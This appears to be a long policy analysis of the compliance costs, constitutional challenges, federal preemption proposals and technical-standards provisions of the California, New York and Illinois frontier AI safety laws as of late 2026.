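Whether several laws cost much more than one depends on how much of the work a company can reuse. Let C be the cost of the work that every state requires, such as writing the framework and setting up a way to detect and report incidents. Let d be the cost of whatever one state requires on top, such as its own registration form. If n states share a template, a developer pays:

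Total = C + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If the laws have nothing in common, the developer can't reuse any work and pays the full cost F of complying with each state:

Total = F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ

In an example with invented numbers, the common work takes 5,000 hours, nearly twice the highest of Rinehart's figures for New York. An hour costs $300, about three times the wage that California's economists used for lawyers. The common work then costs $1.5 million (C), or 0.3% of the $500 million in revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. The work specific to each state takes another 500 hours, or $150,000, so complying with one state alone costs $1.65 million.

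| States with a law | Cost under a shared template | Share of $500 million | Cost under unrelated laws | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.65 million | 0.33% | $1.65 million | 0.33% |
| 3 | $1.95 million | 0.39% | $4.95 million | 0.99% |
| 50 | $9 million | 1.8% | $82.5 million | 16.5% |

The three frontier laws are close to the shared template, so on these numbers the second and third states add $300,000 between them. A company with ten times the revenue would hardly notice. If all fifty states passed laws based on the template, the differences alone would cost $7.5 million, five times as much as the common work. If each state's differences cost $1 million instead of $150,000, the total would be $51.5 million, more than a tenth of the smallest large developer's revenue. Opponents of state laws therefore have reason to worry about small additions, which look harmless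 in any single bill.

Some of the existing additions may cost more than $150,000. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires large developers to share all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. If New York spent $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected to, and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000. Illinois also charges developers, and the yearly audit it requires will probably cost more than any form.

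States could reduce the duplication without changing what developers have to do. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that an existing platform for financial regulation could let states share confidential safety reports securely. This would reduce the burden on developers only if states also agreed to accept a report filed once on the platform, since each state's law would otherwise still require its own filing.

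### The comparison with privacy law

Opponents of state AI laws often point to privacy, where California passed the first comprehensive state law in 2018 and other states followed. The best-known cost estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) projected that if all fifty states had privacy laws, businesses could pay more than $1 trillion over ten years to comply with the laws of states other than their own, including at least $200 billion paid by small businesses.

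MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche* gives the yearly figures behind ITIF's projection. Out-of-state costs would be $98 billion to $112 billion a year. California's law alone would cost businesses $78 billion a year, $46 billion of it inside the state and $32 billion outside. California's 2019 assessment put the in-state cost at about $55 billion, but counted it as a one-time cost of preparing to comply. ITIF's $46 billion would recur every year and total $460 billion over ten years.

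ITIF's projection depends on fifty state laws, but only 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws by January 2026, according to Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants a single federal law. Most followed Virginia's model, so a company that complies with one can reuse much of the work in the next state. California and Maryland have stricter laws, and Crenshaw reports significant costs from these exceptions. The number of laws doesn't show what businesses spent on them, so it can't prove ITIF's figure wrong, but it does undermine the assumption of fifty laws.

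Privacy laws are expensive in total because they cover so many businesses. Rinehart's article on AI costs gives an example from a more recent set of California privacy rules. The state's economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. California's privacy act covers 52,326 businesses, and if all of them had to do an assessment, the total cost in the first year would be $354 million. The frontier laws cost each company far more but cover very few companies. If ten developers each spent the $1.95 million in the example above, the total would be $19.5 million, about one five-thousandth of ITIF's lower yearly figure.

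Privacy rules and frontier laws also require different work. California's privacy rules require businesses to notify people before using automated systems for important decisions about them, and to let them opt out. A business may have to rebuild its software to do that, in a different way for each state. A developer can comply with most of the frontier laws by writing documents and sending them to the right office.

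Privacy law is a better guide to how states can depart from a shared template. Most of the 20 state privacy laws followed one model, but two strict states were enough for the Chamber to complain of a patchwork. A few states with their own frontier AI rules could have the same effect, especially if they were as large as California.

### Startups

Small companies have a good case against state AI laws in general. Engine, a startup group, objects more to the variety of the rules than to any one of them. Some of the rules also carry serious penalties. Tennessee's chatbot law, for example, lets individuals sue for $150,000 in damages. A California bill, AB 412, would make developers keep databases of all the copyrighted material in their training data. Engine says startups have neither the technical ability nor the money to do this.

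Laws on the use of AI can also be costly for each firm. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025) estimates the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that make important decisions about people. Rinehart used four language models to produce the estimate, which is $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. It has the same weaknesses as his estimate for New York, but a bill like this could apply to a very large number of firms. California's State Water Board warned that AB 1018 might even cover Excel workbooks.

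Crenshaw reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising legal and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. That figure measures worry, and owners can worry about laws that don't apply to their businesses.

These complaints don't fit the frontier laws well, because those laws spare small companies the heaviest duties. Even if developers passed their costs on to startups, a developer with $500 million in revenue could recover the whole $1.95 million by raising its prices 0.4%.

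Business trade groups have also argued the opposite. In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that the bill left out small developers, who could build models just as dangerous, citing DeepSeek. They may be right about the danger, but covering small developers would put the burden of compliance on the companies least able to bear it.

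### Developers of open-weight models

State safety laws particularly worry developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and change, because these developers can't recall a model after releasing it or see what people do with it. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, argued that the 2025 version of the RAISE Act would limit access to American models and discourage research, partly because of the steep liability it imposed. The amended law drops the release ban, which was the greatest threat to open models, and gives private individuals no right to sue.

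A startup that uses a little computing power to adapt an open model should not count as a frontier developer, because California and New York both define the term to cover only those who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold themselves.

The original developer's duties are less clear. It must report critical safety incidents involving "its" frontier models, but the statutes don't say whether a copy that a stranger has heavily modified still counts as the developer's own. The three trade groups asked California to say that it doesn't. Their request was reasonable, and adding a sentence to each statute would resolve the question.

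### Delay, legal risk and growth

A delayed release, which none of the estimates based on hours include, could cost a developer more than all the paperwork. If a new model would earn $100 million in its first year, a two-week delay would put off about $3.8 million in sales, roughly twice the cost of complying with all three states in the example.

The frontier laws, however, give developers little reason to delay a release. No state has to approve a model first, and a developer can publish the transparency report on the same day as the model. The Illinois audit isn't a condition of release either. A delay is more likely to come from the developer's own framework, if the company has promised in it to finish certain tests before release. Under these laws, a developer can be fined for breaking that promise, which wouldn't be true if the promise were voluntary.

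The cost of legal risk is harder to estimate. The three trade groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million under SB 53 for "a possible paperwork error" with no time to correct it, and they wanted at least 60 days. They also said that a company may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. A company can amend its incident report later, and the fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million. But the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith doesn't cover late documents. Companies will probably pay lawyers to check every filing. Some may also write vaguer frameworks that are harder to violate, which would save them money but leave the public worse off.

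SB 53 does override local rules on frontier models, so a developer won't also have to comply with separate rules from a city such as San Francisco.

The last worry is about companies that grow past the $500 million threshold, where the heaviest duties begin. A frontier developer that earns $499 million one year and $501 million the next takes on all the extra duties at once. But the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the company can see the change coming, and few companies would turn away business to save $2 million. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a small frontier developer could become a large one immediately if a big company bought it. With fifty laws instead of three, the jump at the threshold would be several times larger.

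Nobody can yet observe the cost of operating under all three laws, because only California's is in force. The most useful evidence would be developers' records of staff time spent on safety documents before and after each law takes effect, and of any releases they postponed. New York's charge may provide a firm number sooner, since the state will have to calculate its office's costs and bill each large developer.

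## Could courts or Congress replace the state laws with one national rule?

A court can strike down a state AI law, but only Congress can put a national law in its place. Opponents of state AI laws have tried both the courts and Congress since 2025, but all three frontier safety laws were still on the books in December 2026.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long held that this power also limits what states can do, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, exists to stop states from breaking up the national market.

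*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm a16z, divides the doctrine into three rules. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. It may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits, a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. And it may not regulate business that takes place wholly outside its borders.

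In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws under the Pike test. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. The lead opinion stressed that farmers could change all their farms, set some aside for the California market, or stop selling there. The cost of complying was not enough to defeat the law, at least where producers could pass some of it on to customers.

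The test survived. Perault and Ramaswamy count six justices who wanted to keep it and three who wanted to abolish it. Four dissenters, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, took the burden on farmers more seriously. They pointed to a 9.2% increase in costs, or $290 million to $348 million in total, and to effects on farmers who might sell nothing in California.

Lawyers disagree about how much remains of the rule against regulating business in other states. Some now treat it as one factor in the Pike test. But in 2025 a federal appeals court relied on it to strike down a Minnesota law on drug prices, because the law controlled sales between companies outside Minnesota.

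### a16z's argument

a16z invests in AI startups, which it calls "Little Tech", and Perault and Ramaswamy argue that many state AI laws fail these tests. They published their article on 2 September 2025, four weeks before California enacted SB 53. Their examples were Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, California's AB 1018 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which still had its ban on releasing dangerous models.

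They argue first that the burdens of these laws fall mostly on people in other states and outweigh the local benefits. Developers everywhere have to write protocols and run assessments, and small companies have the fewest staff to do it. Products may also get worse, because a developer that must assess catastrophic risks has less time for the routine safety problems that affect more people. As for the benefits, they say the laws require procedures but do not directly prevent harm, so a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still sell something dangerous.

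They also argue that AI developers lack the choices pork farmers had. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't keep the model out of New York. A company that gives its product away has no price to raise. A developer can't confine a safety disclosure to one state, because the same model is on sale everywhere.

The argument about published weights is good, and *Ross* doesn't fully answer it. The arguments about free access and disclosures are weaker. Charging nothing is a business decision, and the Court refused in *Ross* to protect producers' "favored" ways of operating. Perault and Ramaswamy admit that a judge might say so, but they reply that one state could then end free access for the whole country. A developer doesn't need to confine disclosures to one state if a single published document satisfies every state.

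Their doubts about the benefits would be hard to prove in court. They concede that a judge who accepted a state's safety claims at face value might find large benefits. Otherwise, the judge would have to weigh the burden of some paperwork against an uncertain chance of a disaster, and courts usually leave that kind of judgement to legislatures.

### Would SB 53 survive?

SB 53 is harder to challenge than the laws a16z chose. It treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and several of the largest companies it covers have their headquarters in California, so a claim that the state is protecting local businesses would fail.

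The burden is also small. At the invented figure of $1.65 million per developer used earlier, ten developers would pay $16.5 million in total to comply with one state's law. That is about a twentieth of the cost to pork producers in *Ross*, and even that larger cost was not enough to defeat California's law. The argument about Little Tech is weak against a law that applies only to companies training frontier models.

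SB 53 is most vulnerable to legal challenge where it affects conduct outside California. Its computing threshold counts training wherever it happens, and a developer that loses control of a model in a Tennessee data centre has to report it to California. But SB 53 doesn't set the terms of sales in other states, as Minnesota tried to do with drugs, and it lets developers decide what to promise in their frameworks. The pork producers lost their case even though they also complained that California was controlling farms in other states.

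A Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53 would therefore probably fail. The First Amendment may be a bigger threat, because the law mainly requires companies to publish information. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, recently found that comparable disclosure rules for social media companies burdened free speech.

### The executive order and the lawsuits

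President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 relied on lawsuits to challenge state AI laws. It did not cancel any of them, and an executive order can't do so without an act of Congress behind it. The Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the lawsuits, and the Commerce Department was due to publish a review by 11 March 2026 flagging "onerous" state laws to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order singled out only one state AI law, Colorado's.

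Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over that law, which would have made developers guard against algorithmic discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI claimed that the law violated the dormant Commerce Clause by regulating conduct in other states, because it applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and that it violated free speech and equal protection.

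The federal government asked to join the case on 24 April 2026, but it didn't adopt the patchwork argument. The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination.

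A federal court paused enforcement of the Colorado law, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Because the state has since replaced the law, the court is unlikely to rule on whether the original burdened interstate commerce.

xAI has done worse in California, where it was the developer that failed to block the training-data law, AB 2013. It sued in December 2025, and its appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in spring 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Like SB 53, AB 2013 is a disclosure law aimed at developers, so the appeal could be a better guide to SB 53's future than anything that happened in Colorado.

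Even a complete victory in one of these cases would remove only one state's law, so companies that want a single national rule need Congress to pass one.

### From the moratorium to the June draft

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with much. In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on these laws to a large budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from the bill. The White House sent Congress new recommendations for a national AI law in March 2026, but Congress hasn't enacted them.

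The next serious attempt to block state laws offered federal duties for developers in exchange. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had supported the moratorium. Trahan wrote that she had come to support a bill because of the unprecedented hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

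That phrase could have reached well beyond the frontier laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) pointed out that the draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. No existing federal law uses the words "specifically regulating", so Bullock looked at how courts had read similar ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law did not allow the state to give. A court might likewise ask whether a company could obey a state's AI law without changing how it trained its models.

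On that reading, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden AB 2013, Colorado's new law and a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden state laws that protect children from chatbots. The draft exempted rules on what happens after a model's release, but a state that requires chatbots to be safe for children is in effect regulating development if a company can comply only by retraining its model.

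Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its preemption clause. Bullock called the draft's federal rules the best anyone had proposed, but thought the preemption clause made the draft harmful overall.

### What the FRONTIER Act would preempt

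Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026.

| | Moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it would bind states | Ten years, later cut to five | Three years | No end date |
| State laws it would block | Laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
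| Federal duties in return | Almost none | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits, licensed assessors for the largest developers |
| What states would keep | General laws and laws that help AI | General laws and rules on the use of released models | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, and government purchasing |
| What happened to it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Sponsors replaced it | In committee |

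The preemption clause in the current bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), section 9, has no end date. Some accounts give it a three-year limit, but that limit was in the June draft. The current clause covers fewer subjects than the draft did, but it would bind states until Congress changed it.

The bill's effect on the three existing laws is less clear. Section 9 says states may not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the listed areas. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. The word "enforce" supports that reading, since states enforce laws they already have. But the word "new" could limit the clause to future laws. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes it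 as overriding new state laws. If a court read the clause that way, California, New York and Illinois could keep their laws, and developers would have four sets of rules instead of one. The sponsors could settle the question by naming the three statutes in the bill.

The clause would also leave parts of the state laws in place on either reading. Its list doesn't include whistleblower protection or bans on releasing dangerous models. California and Illinois could therefore keep protecting employees who report dangers, and New York could argue that it was free to bring back the release ban it dropped in 2026, which worried developers far more than disclosure did. Developers would reply that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme, and courts sometimes strike down state laws for that reason.

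The clause is broader in one respect than its sponsors suggest. The parts on disclosure and audits cover only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models, but the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no mention of size or catastrophe. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a small medical model to report errors that hurt patients. The text gives good reason for a similar worry about patients and consumers, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

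The bill would give developers uniform rules but heavier duties. Its requirements for large developers would apply to a company with just $50 million in revenue over three years, if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. Each day of a violation could bring a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so publishing a framework 30 days late could cost $30 million. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal law. Developers would no longer have to file the same report in several states, but the bill could easily cost them more than the three state laws do now.

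### Would preemption leave a gap?

ARI's main objection is that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private market for checking developers' safety work would take years to build.

The bill's deadlines bear out the first half of this. Section 9 has no starting date, and a federal law without one normally takes effect when the president signs it. Most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, and section 9 did override the existing laws, the timetable would look like this:

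| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | States can no longer enforce their rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. |
| 28 December 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to open a channel for incident reports and write rules on frameworks and auditors' licences |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties would have begun |
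| 1 July 2028 | Large developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it |
| One year after Commerce licenses the first assessor able to take on work | The largest developers must hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safety measures are adequate |

The bill sets no date for the first licence. If Commerce issued it in July 2028, the largest developers would have until July 2029 to hire an assessor. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an assessor would never begin.

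ARI is right about the delay, but the audit market is a poor example of what the country would lose. No state currently has licensed assessors of this kind, and only Illinois requires an audit. The bill would also require a yearly audit, which doesn't need a licensed assessor, starting six months after Illinois's requirement takes effect.

Losing duties that already apply would be more serious. For up to a year, no law would require developers to publish a framework or follow it. For up to six months, a developer whose model escaped its control would have no government office to report to, unless lives were in immediate danger, in which case it would have to tell the police within 24 hours. The leading companies would probably keep their frameworks on their websites, as they did before any law required it, but during that year they could break the promises in them without risking a fine under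 these laws.

Congress could fix this by having each part of the preemption take effect on the same day as the matching federal duty. California would then keep receiving incident reports until Commerce was ready to take over.

### One ceiling, a floor, or a division of labour

A disagreement about who should set the rules underlies the drafting problems. Preemption can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets states add requirements.

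The administration and most industry groups want a federal ceiling, which state rules could not exceed. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. King argues that contradictory state laws could force companies to build separate products for different states, or keep them out of some states altogether. The three frontier laws don't contradict each other, so for now this is a potential problem.

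Bullock has a better argument for federal action. He points out that a federal department can write detailed technical rules and enforce minimum quality, while a state such as Illinois has only a small fraction of that capacity. He says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety measures only in general terms, and that California can't realistically make the company do better.

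Bullock also thinks the lack of a federal law has already caused trouble. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. He argues that Congress should replace such improvised measures with a proper legal process. These arguments support having a federal law, but not necessarily stopping states from having their own, because the Commerce Department would be just as expert if California kept SB 53.

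Alan Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), favours a federal floor, meaning a minimum standard that states may exceed. States could then respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But differences between state laws could return, and even small ones would add up across fifty states.

Utah representative Doug Fiefia would divide regulation by subject, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Perault and Ramaswamy would similarly leave the national market for AI models to Congress and harmful uses within a state to that state. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this division, but it could block part of Fiefia's own planned state bill, which covers incident reports.

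Others think states should act until Congress does. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, made this case in June 2025, when no state had a frontier safety law and Congress was still considering the moratorium. He argued that one state's law couldn't create a patchwork, that other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write their own, and that Congress could still step in if bad laws spread. He wrote that blocking the states would leave the country with no law on catastrophic AI risk.

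He was right about copying, as New York and Illinois later showed. His argument has less force against the FRONTIER Act, because the choice is no longer between a state law and nothing. But his point about timing still applies. Congress can override the states at any time, so it loses little by waiting until a federal replacement works.

Bullock, who like Salib writes for the Institute for Law & AI, would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which robust federal rules would replace state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports for catastrophic risk. According to King, Bullock has called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

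As written, the bill nearly meets Bullock's condition, apart from the broad language on incidents and the gap at the start. The missing end date is harder to judge. Bullock's biggest worry about the June draft was that it would block state laws from 2027 to 2029, which might respond to dangers that nobody took seriously in 2026. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but it would block new state laws on them indefinitely. Commerce could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing. King, who supports the bill, wants Congress to change that.

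### What the midterms change

H.R. 9925 has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on it since 23 July, when the House sent it to two committees. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that month that Congress was unlikely to do anything significant on AI before the November elections. If the bill doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it expires and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

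Democrats won the midterms and will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They will decide which bills get a vote, so a ceiling without strong federal duties is very unlikely. They could also try to pass a floor, but President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules than many of its new members want.

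A bill that both sides could accept would probably resemble the FRONTIER Act, since Democrats would get federal duties with real penalties and Trump would get his single standard. The two sides would still have to agree on when the preemption should start and whether it should end. Meanwhile, New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

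## What do the state laws require of technical standards?

Missing technical standards are a serious problem for a law that requires developers to meet them, but much less of one for a law that requires developers to publish their own plans and follow them. California, New York and Illinois all chose the second kind, so the lack of standards is a weaker objection to their laws than it was to SB 1047. Some supporters of AI regulation complain that the three states achieved this only by requiring very little.

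### Five ways to use a standard

Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model gives amateurs some help with growing a dangerous virus, but the company's experts disagree about whether the help is substantial. What the developer must legally do next depends on how legislators have used technical standards. They have five main techniques, which they can combine.

Legislators can require developers to meet a named standard. The standard would specify the test and the score at which a developer must hold a model back, so the developer could look up what the law requires. If nobody has written the standard, developers can't comply, and a court would probably decline to enforce the requirement.

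State laws can require reasonable care, which means a developer must do what a sensible company in its position would do. Negligence law already places this duty on most people and businesses. Official guidance is evidence of what reasonable care involves, but a court can rule either way whether or not the company followed it. If there is no guidance, the duty still applies, and a judge or jury would compare the company with its competitors and listen to expert witnesses, probably after something had gone wrong. The developer in the example would have to decide about its model without knowing how a court would later see the decision.

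State laws can require a developer to publish and follow its own framework, which lets the company set the limit itself. If it has promised to hold back any model that fails a particular test, it is clear when the promise applies. But its experts will keep arguing if the promise covers models that give "substantial" help. This approach works without any outside standard, but the public gets only as much protection as the company chose to promise.

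A safe harbour treats a company as compliant if it follows a named standard. Companies that don't follow the standard can still show that they obeyed the law in another way. If the standard doesn't exist, nobody can use the safe harbour, so developers are less certain whether they comply, but their legal duty stays the same. A bad standard would do more harm than a missing one, because the safe harbour would protect a company that had run a useless test.

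Finally, legislators can require an audit. Without a technical standard, an auditor can check a developer only against the statute and the developer's own promises. The auditor could confirm that the developer ran the virus test it had promised to run, but would have to rely on their own opinion to decide whether the result was safe enough for release.

### SB 1047 and the word "adhere"

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) relied mainly on a duty of reasonable care. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model. The protocol's protections had to meet the developer's duty to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also banned the release of a model that posed such a risk and required an independent audit every year from 2026.

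SB 1047 gave outside guidance a smaller role. Developers would have had to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST and other standards bodies, and review their protocols each year to account for changes in industry practice. The Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance on preventing risks, but Zvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would not have had to follow it.

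The bill that the legislature passed required developers only to consider guidance, so Zoe Lofgren's earlier complaint that it required companies to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist was too strong. A developer could have considered guidance and then done something else, and if nobody had issued any, it would have had nothing to consider. Lofgren still had a point about the legal risk. A company that ignored NIST guidance would have weakened its own defence, because the Attorney General could have used that guidance as evidence of what a careful developer does.

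Some of the difference arose because legislators amended the bill after Lofgren wrote. The version she read required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. The amendments replaced this with reasonable care, which sounds less like a guarantee. Earlier versions had also given official standards a larger role. According to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee, a state office called the Frontier Model Division would have issued "guidance, standards, and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks". The final bill did not include this division.

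The amendments did not resolve Lofgren's complaint about missing tests. The final bill still required each developer to choose a testing procedure that evaluated with reasonable care whether its model posed an unreasonable risk. If a developer chose carefully among poor tests, a court might accept that as reasonable, but the public would not be much safer.

One clause would have made each protocol state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to tell easily whether the developer had followed them. This would have made protocols more precise without any outside standard. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

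### The standards clauses in the three enacted laws

All three enacted laws include standards in their lists of topics that a developer's framework must cover. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The other two laws use nearly the same language, though New York's requires more detail.

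None of these clauses names a standard or requires a developer to adopt one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told California legislators in September 2025 that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. A company could list the standards it uses and explain why it rejects others. If it used none, it could probably satisfy California by saying so in a sentence or two. New York would expect a longer explanation, but a company could provide one without following any standard.

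SB 53 also encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, and adds that they don't have to.

The clause does have one legal effect. A company that commits to a particular standard in its framework and then ignores it has broken the framework, and the state can fine it. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep firm commitments to standards out of the framework.

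| Technique | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 and vetoed | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a named standard | No | No | No | No |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Yes, with guidance to consider | No | No | No |
| Publish and follow own framework | Yes, called a safety and security protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe harbour | No | Incident reporting only, through a designated federal document | Same as California | Can cover the whole law, if the federal document also requires audits |
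| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The safe harbours in the table are the federal-equivalence clauses. If a state hasn't designated a federal document, developers report to the state as usual, so these clauses don't make any duty depend on a missing standard.

Of all the requirements in the three laws, the Illinois audit depends most on outside criteria. Illinois will require audits from 2028 whether or not anyone has agreed on detailed criteria, but auditors can work from the statute and the developer's framework. California does not yet require audits but plans to write criteria for them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 813, while it was still a bill, as creating a state commission to write standards and procedures for AI auditors.

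### Could a developer promise almost nothing?

Most of the objection about missing technical standards does not apply to the three laws, because developers write their own frameworks. Critics who want stricter laws dislike this arrangement. ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that nothing in California's law stops a big company from declaring that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and that a company can drop a promise just by publishing a new policy. SB 53 also does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model it has already released.

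The text of SB 53 mostly supports this reading. A framework must describe the developer's danger thresholds and safeguards, but no clause requires the thresholds to be sensible or the safeguards to work. The Attorney General could reply that the law refers to applying safeguards "based on the results of assessments", which assumes that a company makes assessments and has safeguards. That argument might work against a company that did nothing, but it would be little use against one that ran a few easy tests and described them honestly.

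ARI is also right that a company can change its promises quickly. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, but sets no standard for how good the justification must be. A company could drop a commitment on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that it couldn't have released under the old framework, and publish the justification at the end of the month.

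A company with an empty framework would still have other duties, such as reporting incidents. It would also have to state on its website, where customers, investors and legislators could read it, that it did nothing about these risks. The embarrassment would probably push a company that sells to banks and governments to address them, but it would have less effect on a company that thinks the risks are imaginary and is willing to say so publicly.

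The frameworks in use since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 suggest that companies differ in how specific their commitments are. OpenAI's framework was specific enough for a watchdog group to allege in February that the company had violated its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". xAI's framework, which according to Bullock describes safety measures only in general terms, is closer to what ARI feared.

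Both companies are subject to SB 53, so the law isn't why one framework is more specific than the other. The law makes it riskier for companies to break their promises, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to make stronger ones.

ARI's other main complaint is that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. ARI expects officials to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. The Illinois audit should help with this from 2028, though it won't strengthen weak promises.

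### What legislators gave up

A state that requires companies to do little more than publish documents and keep their promises has little need for technical standards, because officials can compare what a company wrote with what it did without knowing how dangerous its model is. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have required officials to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. They would have needed either a reliable test or a court willing to rule without one.

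Legislators in California and New York dropped the more demanding duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what California dropped after the veto of SB 1047, including yearly audits, duties that applied before training began and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. New York dropped its release ban. Developers can follow the resulting laws today, but the laws might not stop any of them from releasing a dangerous model.

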